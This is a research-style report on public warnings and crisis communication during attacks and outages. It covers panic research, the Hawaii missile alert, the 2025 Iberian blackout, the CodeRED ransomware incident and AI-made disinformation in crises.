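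People in danger also help strangers. On September 11, 2001, boat crews and officials improvised an evacuation of Manhattan by water. *Making It Worse than What Really Happened* (Baker, 2016) quotes a filmmaker who said the boats evacuated more than 500,000 people in nine hours. Clarke attributes such help to people following the same rules in a disaster as on any other day, and helping whoever is next to them.

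The evidence on panic has limits. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how often people panic. The definition is also narrow, since few cases will qualify if flight must be selfish and make no sense to the person fleeing. Quarantelli himself came to think social scientists should drop the term. Most of the well-known cases involve a danger that people could see, but people may not be able to see that water is contaminated.

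These studies also don't cover runs on supplies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a main fuel line to the US East Coast, and drivers in the Southeast lined up for gasoline until thousands of stations ran out. It made sense for each driver to fill up because everyone else was doing it. There was no stampede, but the buying caused much of the shortage.

### The War of the Worlds broadcast, 1938

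The famous panic over Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* was probably far smaller than people remember. CBS broadcast it on October 30, 1938, staged as a normal program interrupted by repeated reports of a Martian landing. Newspapers described mass terror, and a 1940 study by the psychologist Hadley Cantril made the night a textbook case of panic.

Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that fewer than 50 people, on a generous reading, fled outdoors during the 1938 *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast, in a country of about 130 million. According to Snopes, a ratings firm found that only 2% of the people it surveyed were listening. Newspapers also had a motive to exaggerate the panic because radio was a growing rival, according to Poynter's summary of the historians' argument.

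Quarantelli writes that even in Cantril's data on the War of the Worlds broadcast, only 12% of the audience gave the invasion any credence, and that the accounts of people running away came from press stories, not from the survey. Socolow conceded in an interview with WNYC Studios, however, that nobody has accurate audience numbers. If roughly 2% of Americans were listening and 12% of them believed it at all, about 300,000 people may have half believed in the Martians for a while, but almost none of them ran.

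A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news program about an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the public systematically. Quarantelli reports that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the program at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

### Officials who expect panic

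The belief that people will panic can do harm even if panic is rare. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Clarke's 2002 article recounts that during the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the utility's representatives failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the accident was, in order to "ease the level of panic and concern".

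The baseless stories of violence that New Orleans officials repeated after Hurricane Katrina also changed the emergency response. Baker writes that the federal government suspended rescue work in favor of a more combat-like operation, and that soldiers held residents at gunpoint.

Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it rests on examples, which can't show how often officials stay silent because they fear panic. An official who says little may instead be unsure of the facts, worried about a lawsuit or protecting an investigation. Minnesota's technology agency withheld specifics in July 2026, and nothing it said suggests it was worried about panic.

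In practice, what officials withhold matters more than why, and the harmful thing to withhold is that the water may be unsafe. Blanket reassurance can also damage trust later. Clarke describes how the US Army insisted that no chemicals could escape while it destroyed its old weapons. Mustard gas and sarin later escaped, and researchers found that many people didn't trust the Army's promises.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

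*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes what typically happens between a warning and a response. The model could apply, for example, to a resident whose water utility has lost pressure after an attack and sent out a notice to boil water.

People first have to notice a warning. Their phones may be off, or the warning may go out on a channel they don't use. Residents of Saragosa, Texas, missed tornado warnings on an English-language radio station because they listened to Spanish-language stations. People then have to understand the warning, and some may not understand a notice about "backflow".

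Next she asks whether the threat is real. Lindell and Perry note that people routinely go on treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they aren't, and her tap water probably looks the same as it did yesterday. If she believes the notice, she asks whether it applies to her, which is a common place to get stuck. After a 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, more than a quarter of the people who had received a phone alert said they hadn't thought it was meant for them (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*).

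She only then works out what she could do, which option is best, and whether she has to do it now. She might boil water, buy bottles or go to her sister's. All of these take time or money, so people tend to put them off until they are sure.

People who receive a warning may seek confirmation at any point while deciding what to do. Whenever they can't answer a question about how to respond, they look for more information. This search, called milling, delays action. They usually try a different source through a different channel, so someone warned by text message turns to the radio or a neighbor. If the phone lines are jammed and the utility doesn't pick up, they have to rely on the media and people they know. If the answers conflict, they search again. Lindell and Perry warn that this cycle can continue until it is too late to act.

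They don't claim that everyone goes through every step in order. An extremely credible source can sometimes get people to act at once with no explanation. They also admit that it "still is not entirely clear" what motivates people to protect themselves.

### What a message has to contain

Researchers recommend that a warning include its source, the hazard and its possible effects, the location, the timing, and what people should do. Otherwise, residents have to work these out for themselves.

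Bean and colleagues tested this for the US Department of Homeland Security by asking volunteers to imagine getting a phone warning. Some read a message with all five elements, and others read one with an element missing. The table gives the share of each group that scored above the median on two measures. A high milling score is bad because it means a longer delay.

| Version of the message | High milling | Good grasp of what to do |
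|---|---|---|
| All five elements | 46% | 52% |
| No source | 40% | 64% |
| No hazard | 50% | 47% |
| No location | 50% | 59% |
| No time | 40% | 58% |
| No instruction | 66% | 17% |

The instruction is by far the most important part of a warning. Leaving out the source did no harm, perhaps because volunteers in an experiment, unlike people during an attack, have no reason to suspect a fake.

Longer messages also reduced milling. With the standard 90-character phone alert of the time, 54% of volunteers scored high on milling, compared with 29% with a 1,380-character message. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) also found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search and confirm, but it has the same six authors as the government report, so I would not count it as independent support.

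Later experiments are less encouraging about whether better warnings reduce milling, in which people seek confirmation before acting. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018) gave 401 people one of four tsunami warnings. People who read a fuller, clearer version understood it better than people who read a 140-character one (4.95 against 4.27 on a six-point scale) and felt better able to decide, but they were no more willing to act before confirming the warning.

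In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about five hazards, including a blackout, on New Yorkers. Standardized complete messages improved understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could protect themselves. Sutton's slides, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025), report a sample of 973 and no difference in how much people wanted to look for more information. A replication with 1,676 people in five other US cities again favored the standardized messages.

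All of these studies measure what people say they would do. Research on the Boulder flood offers a partial check because it asked people what they had done. People who received more information in their messages about when the flood would arrive started avoiding flood areas sooner. Overall, a clear instruction is the best-supported way to shorten milling. The other elements of a warning help people understand and believe it, but whether they also make people act sooner is unsettled.

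*A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the US phone alerts it reviewed contained all five elements. The limit rose from 90 characters to 360 during that decade. Longer alerts were more likely to be complete, and 360 characters is enough room for all five elements. For example, a utility in the fictional town of Ashford could include them in about 250 characters, without mentioning hackers: "Ashford Water: LOW WATER PRESSURE across Ashford since 6 AM today. Tap water may carry germs that cause illness. BOIL water for 1 minute before you drink it, cook with it, brush your teeth or make ice. Next update at 6 PM on 98.1 FM and at the library."

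People need to know which uses a boil-water notice covers. Lindell and Perry point out that these notices often tell people to boil drinking water without saying whether that includes water for ice, brushing teeth, washing vegetables or making coffee.

### The Hawaii missile alert, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert in capital letters. It warned of an inbound ballistic missile, told people to seek immediate shelter, and ended "This is not a drill." According to a timeline by Civil Beat (2018), the state's emergency agency cancelled the alert on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, and the governor retweeted the cancellation at 8:24. At 8:30 state officials were on the phone asking the federal government how to send a correction. Phones didn't receive one until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

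The first explanation of the false alert was also wrong. Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018) reported that an employee had accidentally pushed the wrong button. The federal communications regulator later said, in a preliminary report covered by Maui Now, that the employee had believed the threat was real. The regulator blamed human error and inadequate safeguards.

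Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 told people to take shelter but gave no source, arrival time or type of shelter. MPR News (2018) reported that Jonathan Scheuer and his family went to their guest bedroom, then decided the ground floor would be safer. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described people in tears telling relatives they loved them, and a video of adults lowering children into sewers. So many people looked for information that they crashed the Defense Department's website for Hawaii, according to Snopes (2018). A Lyft driver told the blog Nuclear Secrecy that she hadn't believed the alert because the sirens, which the state tests every month, were silent.

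Most residents who answered a survey didn't seek shelter immediately but spent time looking for more information in major news outlets and on social media, according to UGA College of Public Health's *Don't panic*. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) also found that people watched what others were doing, that some were fatalistic, and that symptoms of traumatic stress lingered afterward.

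Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2019) studied tweets about Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, comparing the 38 minutes before a correction was sent to phones with the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, checked whether it was genuine and expressed shock. Afterwards, they denounced the mistake, complained that they hadn't known what to do, and said they distrusted the authorities. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, found that anxious language on Twitter rose steadily during the alert. Among users who had seemed calm beforehand, it stayed above its earlier level after the all-clear.

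During Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, people were terrified, with good reason, and most of them looked for more information. In this case searching helped, since anyone who checked Twitter at 8:20 learned that the alert was false 25 minutes before a correction reached phones. But the state had told residents to expect only 12 to 15 minutes between an alert and a missile's arrival, so if the missile had been real, someone who spent that long checking would still have been in the open when it landed.

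### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Emergency managers often worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm makes the next warning less effective. Most of the research is on tornadoes in the United States, because about three quarters of tornado warnings there are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) likewise found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take protective action.

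*Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) reached a similar conclusion about hurricanes after two evacuations of the South Carolina coast in 1996, the first for a storm that came ashore elsewhere.

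Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Simmons and Sutter count casualties, which are real outcomes, but a county with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast or houses that are easier to destroy. Surveys ask people directly, but people often describe themselves as more careful than they are. Both Trainor's and Lim's teams found that residents had little idea of their county's false alarm rate, so it is hard to see how the rate could change behavior through conscious distrust. I lean toward a modest effect from false alarms that depends on why the alarm was false, since someone who sheltered from a storm that produced no tornado still saw a storm.

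On the afternoon of January 9, 2025, with several large wildfires burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near a new fire on its western edge. It went to nearly all of the county's roughly 10 million residents, most of whom were far from that fire. The message identified the place only as "your area", so recipients couldn't tell from the text that the warning wasn't for them. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but more mistaken alerts went out early the next morning. The county blamed a technical fault rather than human error, and officials begged residents not to turn off the alerts.

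Two nights earlier, officials had made the opposite and much worse error of warning people too late. The Eaton fire started shortly after 6 p.m. on January 7, but western Altadena got no evacuation order until after 3 a.m. Nearly all of the people who died in the fire were in that area. An official who holds back a warning for fear of a false alarm should weigh those deaths against the annoyance of 10 million people.

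People annoyed by alerts can switch them off, and their phones then won't show later warnings, even ones they would have believed. Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, testimony to Congress, cites a national survey that found the highest opt-out rate in Texas, which also issues the most missing-child alerts and routinely sends them statewide. She adds that researchers don't know whether fatigue is the reason people opt out.

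### Which harms are plausible in an attack

People are quite likely to rush to buy bottled water, but a stampede is unlikely. Telling them where and when they can get water would do more to prevent the rush than telling them not to panic.

Delay is the best-documented harm, because people often check a warning before acting on it. An attack gives them more to check than a storm does, since they can't see the danger and may have read that hackers are inside the utility's systems. How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. A household that takes two hours to confirm a boil-water notice may drink a few more glasses of water that is probably fine, but two hours is far too long if the attack has released chlorine gas.

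Taking the wrong action is a less obvious risk and may be more dangerous. Boiling water kills germs but doesn't remove most chemicals, and it can concentrate some of them. If intruders changed the chemical dosing at a treatment plant, that would be grounds for a "do not drink" notice, but many residents who had heard about boil-water notices all summer would boil the water and drink it. The notice would have to say outright that boiling doesn't help.

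People might also ignore warnings, particularly after several precautionary notices in a row or a fake one from a hijacked alert app. The tornado studies don't settle how quickly that would happen. A utility can reduce the risk by ending each notice with a complete all-clear, which says that the danger is over and what people can go back to doing. In experiments that Sutton's slides summarize, people who got a complete all-clear looked for less information afterward and thought better of the organization that sent it.

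## What happens to information when power and networks fail?

Nearly every modern way of getting a warning to people needs electricity at both ends. When the grid goes down, channels fail in an order that depends mainly on who has batteries. The best-documented case is the blackout of April 28, 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds. Nobody had attacked the grid, but residents couldn't have known that at the time, and many suspected hackers.

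### Which channels fail first

Home broadband stops as soon as the power fails, because the router needs mains electricity. A fibre line carries no electricity, so a phone plugged into the router stops working too. Older copper landlines worked during power cuts because they drew current from the telephone exchange, which had its own backup. Phone companies are now retiring copper, in Britain by January 2027. A household with a battery for its router can stay online as long as the equipment further up the line has power. Comms Council UK (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, considers around four hours of backup good practice for powered street cabinets.

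Televisions go off at the same moment, even if the transmitter is still broadcasting. A city's website may well stay up, since data centers have generators, but most residents can't load it. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power cuts spread to the internet, notes that data centers in Spain and Portugal kept running on April 28, but traffic fell by 33% to 70% at four major exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. The Internet Society's *When the lights went out* reports from the same measurements that traffic settled at about its usual overnight level.

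Mobile service lasts longer because many masts have batteries. On April 28 the smaller sites began to fail within 30 minutes, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. Phones then switch to the nearest working mast, which has to carry more traffic while its own battery runs down. Operators can bring in generators, but INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* counts only about two dozen mobile diesel generators in Portugal, or roughly one for every 545 of the country's 13,089 5G base stations.

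Cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone in range of chosen masts, depends on the same batteries. Each mast transmits the message once for all phones, so congestion doesn't slow it down, and the sender needs no phone numbers. SMS alerts go to each number separately and can take hours to cover a country. Neither reaches a phone that is out of charge or has no working mast in range, and some older handsets can't display cell broadcasts.

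FM and AM radio are the most resilient. One transmitter with a generator can cover a city or a region, so a broadcaster has to keep only a few sites running, while a mobile operator has thousands. AM signals travel further than FM, particularly at night. Listeners need only a battery-powered radio or a car radio.

Generators run only as long as someone can refuel them. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*, a review by Spain's markets regulator, CNMC, reports that during the April 28 outage only service stations with their own backup power could sell fuel, because pumps and payment systems run on electricity. Hospital generators worked with few problems. The regulator warns that a longer outage could have kept the country's fuel reserves from reaching the market.

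| Channel | What it needs | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home broadband and fibre phone | Power for the router and for equipment up the line | Seconds; perhaps 4 hours with a home battery | Households that have a battery |
| Copper landline | Power at the exchange, and a corded phone | As long as the exchange has backup | Households that still have copper |
| Mobile calls and data | A working mast and a charged phone | From under 30 minutes to several hours | People in range, if the network isn't jammed |
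| SMS alert | The same, and the operator's message system | The same, but slow to send | Phones still connected when their turn comes |
| Cell broadcast | A working mast and a compatible phone, switched on | As long as the mast | Every such phone in range, including visitors' |
| Television | Mains power at home | Seconds | Homes with their own generator |
| Websites | A running server and a reader who is online | The server may last for days | Mostly people outside the blackout |
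| FM radio | A transmitter with a generator, and a battery or car radio | As long as the fuel | Anyone with a set who thinks to turn it on |
| AM radio | The same | The same | The same, over a wider area, where AM stations remain |

### April 28, 2025, hour by hour

The power failed at 12:33 p.m. in Spain (11:33 a.m. in Portugal). The Portuguese phone company MEO declared a crisis 23 minutes later, according to Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025).

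Most of what is known about the mobile networks that day comes from Ookla, a company that collects signal readings from phones. TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* reported that disruption in Spain peaked in mid-afternoon as batteries ran out, and that more than half of users in some regions had no signal. Portugal's networks were at their worst six to eight hours after the power failed, between about 5:30 and 7:30 p.m. By then, more than one in three mobile users there had no service, according to GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*.

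How long people stayed connected depended heavily on their operator. The Portugal News (2025) reported Ookla's finding that up to 90% of subscribers to Digi, a newer network, had no coverage for more than 24 hours. MEO's subscribers were on average half as likely to lose service at the peak, and Ookla credited this to MEO's widespread batteries.

The trade magazine RedTech reported in *Radio shines in the blackout* that most mobile networks went down within an hour or two. Ookla's readings show a slower and less complete failure, and RedTech may be biased because it covers the radio industry, which performed well that day. But Ookla's figures count only phones with no signal, so they may miss phones that showed a signal but were unusable because the network was congested.

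Portugal's telecoms regulator found that access to the emergency number 112 was "severely restricted on fixed networks" but continued wherever at least one mobile network was working (Lusa, 2025). Network failures also hampered communication among the emergency services.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, first addressed the country at about 6 p.m., five and a half hours into the blackout. Portugal's civil protection authority, ANEPC, began texting the public late in the afternoon. Times of Madeira's *SMS Alerts Citizens About Gradual Power Return* says the messages asked people to stay calm and promised a return to normal in the next few hours. They mentioned no danger and gave no other instructions.

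The texts went out between 6 p.m. and midnight, and only 2.5 million customers received one, according to Portugal Resident's *The day radio won*. ANEPC's messages usually reach about 95% of customers. The authority said the power failure had caused technical problems at the three phone companies, which couldn't send the messages in time. ANEPC had also started sending at about the hour when Portugal's mobile networks were weakest, whereas most masts were still running at noon. It still uses SMS, which is reasonable when the masts have power, and sent a storm warning that way in November 2026, according to ANEPC (2026).

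Engineers restarted the Spanish grid in separate islands, using the connections to France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. They joined the islands as each became stable. BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette, records that they had restored 61% of demand by midnight and 99.95% by 7 a.m. In Portugal, 85 of 89 substations had power by 10 p.m., according to the grid operator REN's bulletin *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). CNMC found that phone failures made the work harder because the people responsible for the electricity network had trouble reaching each other.

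### Battery radios, car radios and the street

Spain's state polling institute, CIS, telephoned 1,752 adults on the mainland over the next two days. In its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), 62.1% said they had listened to the radio during the blackout to find out what was happening. Just under half (49.6%) already had a battery radio at home, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one that day. So at least 9% of adults heard the news on a radio that wasn't in their home. The interviewers didn't ask where, but most likely they listened in cars or with the groups that RedTech described gathering around battery radios in the street.

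Most listeners (89%) rated their main station's information as good or very good, and well over half had mostly listened to one of four national networks. But only 42% of listeners tuned in within an hour of the blackout, and 36% took more than two hours, so roughly a quarter of Spanish adults had heard radio news by 1:33 p.m. Many of the others were probably at work or assumed at first that a fuse had blown.

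The government did less well, with almost 60% of respondents finding its information insufficient and 28.4% finding it sufficient. Of the dissatisfied group, 38% mainly wanted to know more about the cause, 24% wanted officials to appear sooner, and 26% wanted to know when the power would return, which was the only one of the three that would have helped people decide what to do that evening.

The survey shows that radio reached more people than any official text message did. The interviewers asked about no other source, so the results don't show whether radio also reached more people than word of mouth. Some 88% of respondents said that the people around them had behaved well or very well, and 21.5% had felt afraid at some point, which fits the finding that people in disasters are often frightened but seldom panic.

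### The suspected cyberattack

While the power was still out, a Portuguese minister, Manuel Castro Almeida, said that a cyberattack was possible but not confirmed. SAPO Tek's *Apagão* (2025) reported a week later that investigators had almost ruled one out. His answer was honest, but it also let people cite a minister when they repeated the rumor. Other stories had no basis. A fake CNN report claimed that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed Russia. Several news organizations reported that REN had attributed the blackout to a rare atmospheric phenomenon, which REN denied.

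When CIS asked about the cause, 46.2% of respondents named an accident or fault in the electricity system, and 26.6% named a deliberate act such as a cyberattack. Belief in a deliberate act was most common among people aged 18 to 24, at 39.7%, and fell to 17.4% among those aged 65 to 74. Younger people were also less likely to own a battery radio, but this doesn't establish that radio protected people from the rumor, because the age groups differ in many other ways and the published tables don't compare listeners with non-listeners.

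Erokhin and Komendantova found much higher figures on YouTube. In *AI-Driven Analysis of Spanish-Language Crisis Discourse*, they used AI models to classify 76,398 comments on 360 videos about the blackout and found misinformation in 46.1% of them. Only 4.6% of the posts touching on misinformation opposed it. Commenters blamed Russia, Israel, Morocco, the CIA or a government experiment in controlling the population. The researchers caution that commenters don't represent the population and that the models handle sarcasm badly. Some of the comments may also have been reasonable guesses before investigators had reported.

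Within two weeks of the blackout, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), a group at a German university, pieced together the sequence from public statements in *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*. A 49-member panel published the final report on March 20, 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. The causes it found include oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, and power plants in Spain that cut their output quickly or disconnected, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Voltage rose, more plants disconnected, and each loss made the next more likely. None of the causes was an attack, and the association's president called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

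That explanation is correct but harder to repeat than "hackers did it." A utility that really has been attacked will also have trouble convincing residents, who may reasonably ask why they should believe hackers are responsible this time.

### What four hours of battery would buy

In June 2026, Spain's minister for digital transformation announced that mobile operators would need enough backup power to keep 75% of the population covered for four hours, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). The share would start at 50% in the first year and reach 75% in the third. Sites whose failure could affect several regions would need 12 hours of backup, and national control centers would need 24. The government planned to approve the decree by the end of 2026.

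During the blackout on April 28, 2025, four-hour batteries would have kept Spanish phone masts running until 4:33 p.m., almost an hour and a half before Sánchez spoke. In Portugal, they would have run out at 3:33 p.m., well before ANEPC sent its first texts. People could have called their families and the emergency services during those four hours, but they would have received official news only if officials had sent some by mid-afternoon, even if it was just that they didn't know the cause and would speak again at five.

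Estimates of the cost of backup power vary widely. The *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de real decreto* (2025), from Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, estimates that the whole draft decree would cost the companies it covers €51 million to €73 million. In Britain, Ofcom estimates that letting almost everybody reach the emergency services for up to four hours would cost about £1 billion, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Refines Thinking on Cost of Adding Power Backup* (2025). An earlier estimate was £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion for a single hour, which Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience technical report* set out to improve on with data about individual masts.

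Britain's four hours would cost more than ten times as much as Spain's. Britain has more people and aims to cover a larger share of them, and Spanish masts may already have more batteries, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. CNMC calls the mobile requirement justified but complex and costly, which suggests that the Spanish figure may be an underestimate.

### Berlin, January 2026

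On the morning of January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge over the Teltow Canal in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost power in freezing weather, and many homes also lost heating. The last customers got power back on January 7.

A four-hour battery is no help on the second day of a blackout, and people in the area had patchy mobile service or none. Police drove through the streets making announcements over loudspeakers. Unlike the Iberian blackout, this one was local. The power was still on a few kilometers away, so anyone who could travel could charge a phone, read the news and come back to tell the neighbors. The grid operator also said on the first day that repairs would last until about Thursday, which was enough for a family to decide to stay with relatives. The repairs finished a day earlier than estimated.

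The city opened emergency shelters, a form of community hub, but people who couldn't leave home depended on someone coming to them. Emergency crews moved some nursing home residents elsewhere. An old person living alone in a cold flat, with a dead phone and no battery radio, would have learned about the shelters only from a loudspeaker van or a knock on the door.

People also disputed the arsonists' motives. A letter claiming responsibility in the name of the Vulkangruppe, a far-left group, soon appeared, and the authorities treated it as genuine. Some people online thought the wording looked translated from Russian. Residents could not settle the question, but the answer did not affect the repair date.

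### CodeRED, November 2025

In the other recent case, the warning system failed while the power stayed on. CodeRED is a commercial service that US cities, counties, and police and fire departments use to send residents emergency calls, texts and emails. In November 2025 the ransomware group INC Ransom attacked its operator, Crisis24, and encrypted its files. The company permanently shut down the old platform and moved its customers to a new one.

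Local governments across the country lost their alert service through no fault of their own. Some turned to social media and to the federal system that sends phone alerts by cell broadcast, and some planned to send officers door to door. Agencies that had used CodeRED to reach the federal system needed other software or a neighboring agency willing to send alerts for them.

The company rebuilt its contact lists from a backup dated March 31, 2025, so anyone who had signed up after that date had to know to sign up again. The service had never covered everybody, because many people had to enroll to get its messages.

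The attackers also took names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and passwords. Anyone with this data knows who expects emergency messages from their county and how to contact them. That could help them send fake alerts, a risk that a blackout alone does not create.

### Who was reached last

Older people in Spain were the best equipped for the blackout but among the least likely to hear the news. CIS's survey found that 59.9% of people aged 75 and over already owned a battery radio, but only 46.7% heard radio news that day, the lowest share of any age group. Of those who listened, 57% tuned in within half an hour, compared with 29% of listeners of all ages. Those who didn't listen may have had flat batteries or poor hearing, or may not have realized there was anything to hear. Almost four in five people in the group were at home when the power failed, and 8.6% saw nobody during the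 blackout, compared with 3.2% of all adults. The survey included only 213 people in this age group, so each figure could be off by about seven percentage points, but the gap in radio listening is about twice that.

The tables break the answers down by sex, age, education and size of town but not by disability, so the effect on disabled people has to be inferred. A deaf person can't use a radio and relies on text channels, which failed on April 28. A blind person can follow the radio but can't read a notice on a door. A wheelchair user on the eighth floor can't get to an information point when the elevator is out, and an alarm pendant that works through the home router stops working when the router does.

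Speakers of minority languages are nearly as hard to see in the data. People born abroad made up 12.4% of the sample but about 19% of Spain's residents, and a telephone survey probably misses those who speak little Spanish. The most popular radio stations broadcast in Spanish, with some in Catalan or Galician, so a recent arrival from Ukraine could have listened all afternoon and learned only that something serious had happened.

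People in the countryside may fare worse next time, even with the new batteries. CNMC points out that operators can meet a target of 75% of the population by concentrating on towns and leaving rural masts without backup. Rural areas have fewer alternative masts, lose power more often in bad weather, and are harder for repair crews to reach, as happened in western North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024. The regulator suggested a separate minimum for rural areas. In Britain, a member of parliament asked in May 2026 what proportion of rural masts have backup power, and the minister replied that the government does not hold that information (Parallel Parliament, *Mobile Phones*, 2026).

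## How could AI-generated content disrupt crisis communication during an attack?

Any channel that still works during an attack can carry false content as easily as true. People faked notices and doctored photographs long before AI, and AI mainly makes this easier. One person without special skill can now make a realistic video of a burning substation, or 50 versions of the same bogus alert. The harm depends on which decision the content interferes with. Residents have to decide whether a warning is real, whether it applies to them and what to do about it, and they usually check with someone else as they do. Emergency managers have to decide which reports to believe and where to send crews.

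### The Turing Institute's 15 crises

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to spread false or inflammatory material. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald wrote the report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*). They reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident involving AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

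According to Stockwell's *Riot Starter* (2026), AI shapes what people see at three stages, when someone makes the content, when accounts and websites spread it, and when chatbots repeat it to people who ask. AI played a part in the first two during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. People used AI to make songs that called for attacks on Muslims. A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. Its owners set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of "passive income", according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*.

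The count of 15 doesn't measure how often crises involve AI, because the researchers were looking for cases that did. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell also told the Newseria news agency that AI tools had produced only around 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections. The crises in his articles are murders, riots and wars, not outages, so applying them to a town whose water has failed takes some inference.

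### Impersonated officials

A false instruction from a fake official interferes with people's decisions about what to do. If people trust the apparent source enough, they may also act without checking with anyone else. For example, if a convincing fake video showed the mayor lifting a boil-water notice, some residents would go back to drinking unboiled tap water, reasonably following what they believed was official advice.

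Documented cases of an AI-made official giving the public false safety instructions during an outage are hard to find. The nearest cases come from wars. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a deepfake (a realistic AI-made recording of a real person) that seemed to show Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat during the brief conflict with India in May 2025. Pakistanis who believed the video might have misjudged the danger, but it contained no instructions to evacuate or stay put.

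A case from Sudan is closer to a false order. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to tell soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most people who replied distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Some people believed the recording and rejected only the presenter's account of it. If residents judge fake recordings of their mayor the same way, the mayor's supporters and opponents will believe different ones. But instructions about tap water are less political than a civil war, so the comparison may be limited.

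Fakes of officials also attract official attention out of proportion to their audience. In 2025 an AI-made video falsely showed George Freeman, a Conservative member of the British parliament, defecting to another party. It came up at Prime Minister's Questions although only about 2,000 people had viewed it, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). The study assessed 112 fact-checked items, including 66 videos. In 21 of the videos, only the sound was suspected of involving AI. A cloned voice doesn't need video, so it can also be used in a phone call or a forwarded voice message.

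*AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends that agencies teach the public to recognize common fakes, including fabricated official warnings, before each hurricane or wildfire season. This teaching helps less if an attacker has taken over an agency's real account, because the false warnings then come from a genuine source.

### Invented evidence of damage and its cause

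On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture spread on social media that seemed to show a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and bridges, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

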